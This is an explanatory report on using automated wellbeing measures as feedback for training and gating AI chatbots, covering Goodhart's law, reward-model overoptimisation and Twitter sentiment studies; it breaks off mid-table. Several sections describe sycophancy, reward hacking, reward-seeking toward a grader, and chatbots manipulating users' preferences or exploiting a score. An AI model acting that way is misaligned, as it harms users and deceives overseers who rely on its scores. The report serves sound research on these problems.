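# Can automated measurement of population wellbeing be trusted as feedback for AI systems?

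## What is measured, and what it means to use it as feedback

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a person's life is going for that person. Health is part of it, and pleasure and friendship may be too. Money is only a means to it (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2025), so a rise in income does not by itself show that anyone's life has improved.

Psychologists and statisticians usually study something narrower, subjective wellbeing, which is how people experience and judge their own lives. They measure it with survey questions, for which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, publishes guidelines. According to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), close to 90% of member states had a life-satisfaction question in a nationally representative household survey by 2023, and over 80% asked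 it every year.

Automated measurement means using computers to estimate a population's wellbeing from what people write or from signals their devices pick up, while asking them few or no questions. It interests AI developers and regulators because chatbots now talk with very large numbers of people, often about personal matters. An operator who could see whether those people were doing better or worse could adjust the chatbot accordingly.

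### Affect, life satisfaction and purpose

The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into three components. Affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given time. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life, usually given as a number from 0 to 10. Eudaimonia, a Greek word for a flourishing life, here means the sense that what one does is worthwhile and meaningful. The OECD recommends separate questions about good and bad feelings, because a person can feel both very happy and very sad on the same day.

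A person can score high on one component of wellbeing and low on another. A student in the month before final exams may feel wretched on most days but be fairly satisfied with life and sure that the work is worth doing. An AI tutor that made the month more pleasant by letting the student skip the hard parts would improve affect, but might well later lower the student's life satisfaction and sense that the work is worthwhile.

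Which component matters most depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, which makes affect, added up over time, the thing to measure. The best-known objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user the experience of, say, writing a great novel without the user having written anything. Many people think such a life would go badly however good it felt. Desire theorists, who hold that wellbeing is the fulfilment of desires, can explain why, since the user wanted to write a novel and did not. Life satisfaction comes nearest to measuring wellbeing in their sense, because it is a judgement of how far life matches what one wants from it. But fulfilling some desires seems to do no good. Derek Parfit imagined a free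 drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving for itself every morning, so that an addict fulfils many desires and gains nothing. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond any pleasure or satisfied desire they bring. If they are right, all three components leave something out. Even the question about purpose records only a feeling that life is worthwhile, which a person can have while losing their friends.

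### Five ways of producing a number

Life-satisfaction surveys are the most established method. People answer a question such as "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your life as a whole?" on a scale from 0 to 10, and the result is the average answer. The OECD advises asking at least once a year and reaching at least 2,000 people, ideally 5,000 or more. The question takes only seconds to answer, so the expense comes from finding and interviewing a representative sample.

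In experience sampling, a phone alerts people at moments they do not choose, and they report how they feel. Scollon (2018), in *Non-Traditional Measures of Subjective Well-Being and Their Validity*, reports that four to seven alerts a day is typical and that each takes under a minute to answer. Researchers average the answers to measure a person's affect over days or weeks. Some participants find the alerts irritating, and researchers usually have to offer good incentives.

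Sentiment analysis uses text that people have already written, such as social media posts or messages to a chatbot. A program scores how positive or negative the language is, and the analyst averages the scores over a day, a region or a group of users. The averages can be updated as fast as people write, at almost no cost per message.

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can also act as the rater. A developer gives it a conversation and asks for a number, such as how distressed the user seems on a scale from 1 to 10. It can rate every conversation on a service for the price of the computing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used such graders throughout a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 British residents talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

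Passive sensing makes little or no use of words. Phones, watches, cameras and microphones record movement, sleep, heart rate, facial expression or tone of voice, and a statistical model uses the recordings to estimate mood or stress. The readings can be continuous and cheap for anyone who already owns the device, but the loss of privacy may be large.

The last three methods, the automated ones, are all hard to validate because subjective wellbeing has no standard to check them against, as a tape measure provides for height. Lucas (2018) explains in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* that no such standard exists because subjective wellbeing is the person's own evaluation. Researchers mostly check automated scores against self-reports, so any flaw in the self-reports carries over to the automated scores.

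### Correlation, reliability, validity and effect size

A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together across people, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise in step, at 0 they have no such relation, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants how severe their problem was and had a language model grade its severity from the transcript. The two ratings correlated at .35. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, this means that if we pick two participants at random, the one who reports the more severe problem will also get the higher grade from the model about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

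Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. Lucas reports that when researchers asked people the same life-satisfaction question twice within an hour-long interview, the two sets of answers correlated at only .62. Estimates from long-running panel studies are about .67 and .75. Suppose that answers on the 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation (SD, the typical spread across people) of 2 points and that reliability is .67. The typical error in one person's answer is then 2 × √(1 − 0.67), a little over one point, so a 7 could easily come from someone whose settled view is a 6 or an 8. In an average over 2,000 people, such errors shrink to about 0.03 points, so a noisy question can still be useful for measuring populations. But an error that pushes everyone's answer in the same direction does not shrink, however large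 the sample.

A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. One way to test this is convergent validity, the degree to which it agrees with other accepted measures of the same thing. Lucas cites an average correlation of .42, across many studies, between people's reports of their own wellbeing and reports by others who know them. The correlation looks low partly because noise in the reports limits how high it could go. If both reports had a reliability of .67, the highest expected correlation would be √(0.67 × 0.67), or .67, even if both measured exactly the same thing.

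Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence when their methods differ. Two scores that a program computes from the same chat transcript may correlate only because both respond to the same phrases, and we would then learn little from the correlation about the person who wrote them.

Effect size states how much difference something made. Researchers often express it in SDs, so that they can compare results from different scales:

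effect size = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ SD

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), for example, reports that one month after a single session with a chatbot, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the group that used it and by 7.26 points in the comparison group. Individual changes had an SD of roughly 10, so the difference of 2.58 points is 0.26 SD. This means a random member of the chatbot group had about a 57% chance of having improved more than a random member of the comparison group. The choice of SD matters, because dividing the gap between the two groups' final scores by the SD of those scores gives 0.31.

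### Why ratings given during a conversation are not enough

Developers already train AI systems on human feedback. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare candidate replies, and training makes replies like the ones they prefer more likely. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want providers to offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. They accept that the standard method works where people can judge success at once, as with working code. It works less well for advice about a marriage or a career, where the reply that pleases someone is often not the one that helps, and the difference may take weeks to show.

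The best evidence for such a gap comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked with their version every weekday for four weeks. They rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The warmer versions also left people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but made no detectable difference to emotional health over the month (0.00 SD, plus or minus 0.05). A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have chosen a warmer version and overestimated its benefits.

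Early measurements can also make a chatbot's effect on wellbeing look worse than it does later. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot scored lower on wellbeing immediately afterwards than people who had chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later the difference had gone, and the advice appeared to have neither harmed nor helped, although 75% of those given advice said they had followed it.

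Some researchers survey the same people again later, but this is slow and people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and followed up about a year later. Using the chatbot for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, but only 37% of the users answered the second time. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the drop-outs, but without random assignment it is still hard to tell whether the companions lowered wellbeing or whether people whose wellbeing was already declining relied on them more.

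Asking also costs money. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of personalised chatbots, paid 992 people $20 an hour for five daily sessions averaging 26 minutes, or about $43,000 before bonuses. The paper describes the effects of such systems outside the conversation as still largely unexamined. An automated measure is attractive because it might be as plentiful as thumbs-up ratings and closer to what happens to people afterwards, though whether any existing measure is both is a separate question.

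### Audit, release gate and training signal

A developer can use a wellbeing score in three ways. In an audit, the developer or an outside body uses it to check a system already in service. As a release gate, the score helps decide whether a new version ships. As a training signal, it adjusts the model itself. These uses differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the system is selected or trained to raise the score.

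An ordinary chatbot update could include all three. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. In training, the model writes replies to prompts, the replies receive ratings from several reward signals, and highly rated replies become more likely. Staff then run automated tests on the candidate model, try it themselves and give it to a small number of users. They compare these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the current version. After launch, they monitor how people use it.

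Suppose OpenAI added a wellbeing score computed from users' messages, and the score rose whenever people wrote cheerfully, whatever the state of their lives. In an audit after launch, this flaw would produce a wrong report and possibly a wrong decision to withdraw the update, but it wouldn't change the model itself. If the score were used at a release gate, a version that happened to draw cheerful messages would have an advantage. This effect would be limited because a company makes few such choices; OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The score would have far more influence if it were applied to each of the many smaller adjustments that OpenAI tests separately before combining them. If it were used as a training signal, it would affect every reply rated during training. Anything in the replies that made users write more cheerfully would become more common, including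 changing the subject when someone mentioned a bereavement. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target.

In practice, these uses overlap. An audit becomes a release gate once managers withdraw versions that do badly on it, and it starts to act like a training signal if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes. The same signal can also be used for two purposes at once. OpenAI was already using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its trials with users when, in April 2025, it added the same kind of rating to the reward signals for an update. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. A release gate offers little protection against a fault in the training signal if both use the same ratings.

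## What happens to a measure when a system is optimised for it

Let V be people's true wellbeing and U the score used as a proxy for it. A developer who wants to raise V can measure only U, so they choose or train a system that raises U. Whether V also rises depends on why the two were correlated before the optimisation.

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government tries to use them to control the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several of them can affect a single score at once.

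### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of random error. If a score equals the true value plus noise, the option with the highest score probably has a high true value but also benefited from luck. If a company tries twenty versions of a chatbot on separate groups of users and keeps the version whose users score highest, that version is probably better than average, but its users probably also happened to have a good week, so the score overstates the benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest form. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, notes that the top scorer is still the best bet, and that a second measure with independent errors can show how good it is. The company could get such a measure by testing the winner again on new users.

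In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A wellbeing score can fail this way if the developer fitted too simple a rule. If a little encouragement improves people's mood, a straight line fitted to the mild cases implies that more encouragement is always better, though the benefit may level off or reverse. The score can also fail if a different process produces the extreme values. Livelier language may go with better mood in ordinary messages, while the most euphoric messages may come from someone in a manic episode. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and says the extremal form is harder to anticipate.

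Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure U is correlated with a goal V, but raising U does not raise V. For example, people who feel well tend to write cheerfully. A chatbot that offers its users ready-made cheerful replies to tap will raise any score computed from their messages, even if none of them feel better. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that this problem disappears when one only picks among existing cases without changing anything. A release gate that picks among finished versions of the chatbot still has the problem, because each version has already influenced the users whose messages supply its score, so the gate would choose the version with the ready-made replies.

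In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. If a regulator made a chatbot's licence depend on its users' wellbeing score, the operator might close the accounts of the most distressed users, or send the survey just after a pleasant exchange. An AI system could also exploit the measure if it could work out where its score comes from. Keeping the measure secret may help against human adversaries, but Garrabrant doubts it would work against a superintelligent one.

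### How much wellbeing comes with a high score

The regressional form has simple mathematics. Measure U and V in SDs from their averages, and assume that they are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. Call their correlation r, and split V into two parts:

V = rU + E

Here E is whatever part of V remains after subtracting rU. The covariance of V with U is r, and the covariance of rU with U is also r, so the covariance of E with U is zero. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance implies independence. The average of E is therefore zero whatever the score, which leaves

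expected V when U equals u = r × u

The best of 450 random options would score roughly 3 SD above average. An option with a score of 3 SD has an expected true value 0.75 SD above average if r is 0.25, and 1.92 SD above average if r is 0.64. Both correlations come from research on social media posts, which the next section examines. The weaker measure also makes the choice riskier. Since E has an SD of √(1 − r²), the chance that the chosen option's true value is below average is about 22% with the lower correlation and 0.6% with the higher one.

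On these assumptions even a poor measure is worth using, because expected wellbeing always rises with the score and an analyst who knows r can correct the exaggeration. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive an equivalent formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They note that if random error of this kind were the only problem, pushing a score higher could never lower true performance. In their experiments, described below, pushing the score higher did lower it.

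### Why correlations across people do not carry over

The formula requires the correlation across the versions of an AI system that the developer is choosing among. The 0.25 correlation is across people, and the 0.64 correlation is across counties. Counties differ in income, health and age, all of which may affect both how satisfied people are and what they post. Switching chatbot versions changes none of these directly. Versions differ in tone, reply length and readiness to disagree, which may affect how users write much more than how they live.

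A toy calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a score is the sum of true wellbeing and an unrelated component for cheerful style. If wellbeing has an SD of 1 unit across counties and style has an SD of 1.2, the score's correlation with wellbeing is 1 ÷ √(1² + 1.2²), or 0.64. Now suppose the same program scores versions of a chatbot, whose effects have an SD of 0.02 units on wellbeing and 0.2 on style. The correlation drops to 0.10. Choosing a version that scores 3 SD above the mean then improves wellbeing by 3 × 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.006 units, about 300 times less than the 1.92 units we would expect using the county figures. If some versions draw cheerful messages by steering users away from painful subjects, the correlation could be negative.

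Small differences between versions are realistic, as the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues showed for warmer and colder versions of one model.

Medicine has long experience with this problem because researchers often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for a slower outcome such as survival. After a heart attack, patients whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its investigators confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients to the drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported that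 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate, but they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, and they more than doubled the death rate.

For this reason, a correlation across patients is not enough to validate a surrogate. Statisticians check across many randomised trials whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. The equivalent for AI would be to assign users at random to many versions of a system, measure each version's effect on U immediately and on V months later, and correlate the two sets of effects. Each version would supply one data point, so this would take dozens of long trials. Even then, the result might not hold for a new version that worked differently, just as evidence from one class of heart drug may not apply to another.

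### Rare but very large errors

The derivation also assumed that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. Suppose instead that a score equals V plus ordinary error of the same size, except that in one case in 1,000 a fault, such as a user pasting in the lyrics of a happy song, adds 10 SD. Raising the threshold from 3 to 7 then makes the choice worse. Among options that score above 3, average wellbeing is about 1.7 SD above normal, because most of them are good. Above 5, it falls to 0.45 SD, because about five in six owe their score to the fault. Above 7, nearly all of them do, and average wellbeing is only 0.03 SD above normal.

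Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call an error heavy-tailed if the probability of larger errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average V of the selected options falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. When the independent error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, average V rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether over-optimising is merely useless or harmful.

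As a standard precaution, developers penalise the model during training for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's replies have changed. Developers hope the score will remain accurate for replies like the original ones. The precaution fails when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that a model can then reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point, by very rarely giving a vastly overrated reply. A reply that earns a million undeserved points, given once in 10,000 conversations, raises the average by 100 points and leaves the model's behaviour otherwise almost unchanged.

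It is uncertain how common heavy tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, programs trained to predict which reply people would prefer, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. However, they note that their encouraging theorems assume errors unrelated to true value, which seems unrealistic. They also note that a reward with an upper limit rules out the catastrophic case. A life-satisfaction answer from 0 to 10 has such a limit, so a single answer can change the average only by a limited amount. But a system could still push many answers towards 10 for reasons unrelated to people's lives.

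### Over-optimisation during training

Gao and colleagues were the first to chart in detail how true performance changes as training on a proxy continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as true performance. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

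They tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α reflects the initial gains and β the growing errors. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. The gain disappears completely at twice the peak distance with best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning.

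Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produced replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. Their language models were versions of GPT-3, which were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and the paper cautions that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

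*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to methods that learn from preferences directly, with no separate reward model. It reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent the decline, so leaving out an explicit score does not solve the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer can safely go. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, they show that the best achievable true gain grows roughly as

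√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation stops increasing the true benefit and may reduce it. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on M. The gain grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), the 500-fold increase across that range would raise it by only 40%.

For a wellbeing score, the scarce data would be measurements of how people fared later. The slow growth is partly good news, since a few thousand measurements might support much of the possible gain if the developer stopped optimising early enough. These measurements would be very noisy, though. The pattern roughly held when Aouad and colleagues tested labels of which about a third were wrong, but in the breakup study described earlier, comparing one chatbot user with one member of the comparison group would give the wrong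 direction of effect about 43% of the time. More data would not fix biased measurements, because the proxy will learn the bias. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold score and what people actually want.

### Which habits spread in training

The curves show how far true performance falls, but not which behaviours replace the good ones. One approach to that question uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, a trait becomes more common at a rate equal to its covariance with reproductive success, which is replaced by reward when the equation is applied to training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the idea on small language models by labelling their possible actions with a trait that was correlated with reward. Traits positively correlated with reward spread, negatively correlated ones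 became rarer, and the changes closely matched the equation. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. Training could therefore spread flattery if flattering replies happened to earn higher wellbeing scores, even if the flattery did not cause those scores.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 3 December 2026) presents a broader framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly (Meinke, 2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*). Reward hacking, by contrast, means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend, which a simple program can do without any concept of reward.

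The prediction is based on the idea that a trick for one kind of conversation earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can work in all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. This matters for wellbeing scores because general-purpose chatbots handle every kind of conversation. A model trained on such a score might learn to work out which reply would raise it, which would bring adversarial Goodhart into training itself.

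Evidence that training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of o3 from a single training run sided more with what they predicted their grader would reward. vigji ran the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Differences in how the two models were trained could explain this, so the null result does not refute the prediction about variety. Testing that prediction would require changing the variety while holding the amount of computing constant.

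### Five ways a wellbeing score can rise

A population wellbeing score is an average of recorded answers, or of recorded behaviour used in place of answers. The average can rise because of a change in people's lives, who takes part, how they turn their state into an answer, the standards by which they judge their lives, or how the data are recorded.

| What changes | How a chatbot could cause it | Does wellbeing rise? |
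|---|---|---|
| People's lives | It helps a user find work or repair a friendship | Yes |
| Who answers | Unhappy users find it tiresome and leave | No |
| How people answer | Users learn that it responds better to upbeat messages | No |
| People's standards | It persuades a lonely user that few adults have close friends | Disputed |
| The recording | It fills the transcript with phrases that a grading program overrates | No |

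Average wellbeing can easily appear to improve when only the mix of people answering has changed. Suppose 1,000 users have an average life satisfaction of 6, and 100 of them, who average 3, stop using the service. The average among those who remain is 6.33. With an SD of 2, this is a rise of about 0.17 SD, though nobody's life has improved. Following the same people over time guards against this only if those who leave still answer, and in the study of Character.AI users most of them did not.

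The reporting function, the rule by which a person turns an inner state into an answer on a scale, is harder to check. If a chatbot responds warmly whenever users say they are doing well, someone who used to rate a certain sort of week 6 may start to rate it 7. A randomised trial can show that a version of the chatbot raised the score, but not whether it improved people's lives or changed how they use the scale. Telling these apart takes other evidence, such as reports from friends or records of what people did.

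A person whose standards have changed sincerely judges their life to be better. Whether it is actually better depends on what wellbeing is. On an objective-list theory, the lonely user still lacks friends and has gained nothing. A desire theorist might say that someone who no longer wants more friends lacks nothing in that respect, or might discount a desire that came from manipulation. No measure can settle this dispute, so a developer who treats every rise in life satisfaction as a success has taken a side, perhaps without noticing.

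Most institutions whose work affects wellbeing have only some of these routes open to them. A new bus line may improve people's lives and change who lives nearby, but it involves no conversation with residents before they fill in a survey. A chatbot may talk with the same person every day and adapt to what they say. It can influence whether they keep using the service, how they describe themselves and what they expect from life. It also writes half of the transcript that a grading program reads, and may ask the survey question itself.

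All of this can happen without the system planning it, because training reinforces whatever came before a high score. Some routes raise the score sooner than others. A user's tone can change within minutes, while a friendship may take months to repair. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, in which feedback gets sparser and noisier the longer an outcome is delayed, and training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. Unless something blocks the other four routes, improving people's lives will often be the slowest way to raise the score.

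### When the system can change what people want

Most methods of training AI on human feedback treat a person's preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead model a person's reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome, as something that can change over time and that an AI system's actions can influence. They show that training which ignores this influence can reward a system for altering people's preferences in ways those people would not want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, raises the same concern about markets, where a system may become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

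A system trained on users' final ratings of their lives will learn to change what users want when that raises ratings more than helping them does. For example, a user might want to stop gambling. One system helps, and after a difficult year the user rates life at 6. If another system instead gradually persuades the user that gambling is a fine hobby, the user, now content to gamble, rates life at 8, though by the user's original standards this outcome deserves a 3.

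Scoring every outcome by people's original standards would remove that incentive, but it would also penalise good changes. Someone who comes to love music, or who gives up an ambition that was making them miserable, has different standards afterwards and may be right to prefer the new ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either leaves room for undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

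They find that the length of time over which a system is optimised also matters. A system trained only on the response to its next message gains little from slowly changing a person. Short horizons do not remove the problem, though, and systems trained on users' immediate reactions have learned to manipulate some of them, as a later section describes. Longer horizons create a difficulty for the case for measuring wellbeing. The long-term training that Anderson and colleagues propose would reward outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards goals, but it would also give a system more to gain from changing the person, and a persuasive system can change both what people regret and what goals they have.

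## Sentiment in what people post

Researchers have applied sentiment analysis to whole populations for more than fifteen years. They have mostly used posts on Twitter (now X) because these were public and easy to collect in bulk.

### Counting happy words

The best-known instrument of this kind is the Hedonometer, which a team at the University of Vermont built to track the happiness of Twitter users day by day. In *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011) built its word list from the 5,000 most frequent words in each of four sources (tweets, Google Books, the New York Times and song lyrics), which gave 10,222 different words. Online workers rated how each word made them feel, from 1 for sad to 9 for happy, and the researchers averaged 50 ratings per word. "Laughter" scored highest at 8.50, "truck" scored 5.48 and "terrorist"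 scored lowest at 1.30.

To score a text, a program counts how often each rated word occurs and takes a weighted average. If h is a word's rating and f is the number of times it occurs,

happiness of the text = sum of (h × f) ÷ sum of f

The researchers leave out words rated between 4 and 6 because neutral words such as "the" are so common that they would outweigh the rest. The remaining 3,686 words make up about 23% of the words in tweets.

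Take an invented post: "Happy, happy reunion! Excellent food. The headache!" The program ignores "the" and looks up the other words: "happy" (8.30, twice), "reunion" (6.96), "excellent" (8.18), "food" (7.44) and "headache" (1.98). The score is

(2 × 8.30 + 6.96 + 8.18 + 7.44 + 1.98) ÷ 6 = 6.86

This is well above the Twitter average of about 6. The score would be the same whether the writer had a lovely day that ended with a sore head or was complaining sarcastically about relatives.

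The method also handles negation badly. *A year of pandemic*, a study of Twitter data from ten countries, gives the example "I did not enjoy the holiday". "Enjoy" scores 7.66 and "holiday" 7.96. The method scores "not" as a separate negative word, which lowers the average but does not reverse the meaning of "enjoy".

Dodds and colleagues accept that their method is unreliable for single sentences and rely on large amounts of text to compensate. But more text cancels out errors only if some raise the score and others lower it. In May 2010, the score fell the day after the last episode of the TV series *Lost*, partly because the word "lost" has a low rating of 2.76. The lowest score in three years came when news broke of Osama bin Laden's death, because people were writing "dead", "killed" and "terrorist", although many of them were celebrating. The Hedonometer team now masks a few words whose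 meaning depends heavily on context, but this only helps with words that someone has noticed.

Scores are highest on Christmas Day, but this is weak evidence that the method works, because "Christmas" is itself among the 50 most positive words on the list, according to *Positivity of the English language* (Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues, 2011). The score would tend to rise on 25 December even if the people typing the word were miserable. Dodds and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how people appear to others and cannot see anyone's inner state.

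### Facebook's happiness index

Facebook had a similar measure, the Gross National Happiness index. It counted positive and negative words using lists from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program widely used in psychology. It then put the two frequencies on a common scale and subtracted the negative from the positive. In 2010 Adam Kramer, a researcher at the company, applied the index to the posts of 100 million users. It followed a weekly cycle and rose on national holidays, as one would expect of a measure of happiness.

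Researchers then compared the index with life satisfaction, the usual benchmark for such measures. Every day for a year, they gave a standard life-satisfaction questionnaire to an average of 34 Facebook users and averaged the answers by day, week and month. The index's correlation with the answers was negative but not significant. *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* (Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, gives the results for each word list. Positive words showed no significant relation to life satisfaction. Negative words were more common when people were more satisfied, with correlations of .13 across days, .37 across weeks and .72 across months.

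The daily result is weak evidence, because the average of 34 answers varies by about 0.17 SD by chance, and a country's life satisfaction probably changes much less than that overnight. The monthly averages rest on about 1,000 people each, but there were only twelve, so a shared seasonal pattern could explain the .72. The test shows that an index can have a sensible weekly cycle and peaks on holidays without tracking life satisfaction, but it does not show that gloomy language is a sign of a good life.

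Text may work better for tracking shared moods. Kjell and colleagues describe a study in which readers of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* gave 268,128 responses to a question about their mood the previous day. Over 20 days, the average answer correlated at .93 with a score computed from text in the newspaper's online forums. A repeat of the study with Austrian tweets found a correlation of .63, though with so few days the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from .26 to .84.

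### Learning from survey answers

Most recent work replaces fixed word ratings with supervised learning. Researchers collect texts already paired with the measure they want to predict, such as posts by people who have reported their life satisfaction. They train a program to find the combination of words that best predicts this measure, then test it on texts not used in training. This method can link a word to high or low satisfaction whatever its dictionary meaning.

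The labels used to train a model can describe sentences, people or places. Some models learn from sentences that readers have marked as positive or negative. Others learn from people's posts paired with their survey answers, or from all the posts in a county paired with the county's average survey answer. Newer systems use large language models, which represent each word in its context, so "down" in "I'm feeling down" is represented differently from "down" in "I'm down for it".

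Researchers have also changed how they combine posts. Early studies pooled all the tweets from a region, so a person who posted 500 times counted 500 times as much as someone who posted once. If nine residents each write one gloomy tweet and an automated account posts 91 cheerful advertisements, 91% of the tweets are cheerful. Averaging within each account and then across accounts reduces this to 10%. Kjell and colleagues report that averaging by person raised the mean accuracy of predictions for 27 county health measures from a correlation of .59 to .63.

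### Twitter and life satisfaction in 1,208 counties

The most thorough comparison of these methods is by Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*. They used 1.53 billion English tweets with known locations to compare the language of 1,208 US counties with 1.73 million answers to Gallup telephone surveys between 2009 and 2015. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and said whether they had felt happiness, worry or sadness for much of the previous day.

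The two standard word lists gave results in the wrong direction. Counties that used more of LIWC's positive words had lower life satisfaction (a correlation of −0.21), and so did counties that scored higher on the Hedonometer's list (−0.27). Supervised models did better. The best were trained directly on other counties' survey results, and their predictions correlated with the four survey measures at 0.51 to 0.64, with the highest correlation for sadness and 0.62 for life satisfaction. Counties' average life satisfaction has a standard deviation of only 0.17 points on the ladder, so these predictions of it are typically wrong by about 0.13 points, although some of this error comes from noise in the survey.

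Most of the correlations with life satisfaction nearly vanished when Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education:

| Method | Correlation with life satisfaction | After controlling for income and education |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive words | −0.21 | 0.02 |
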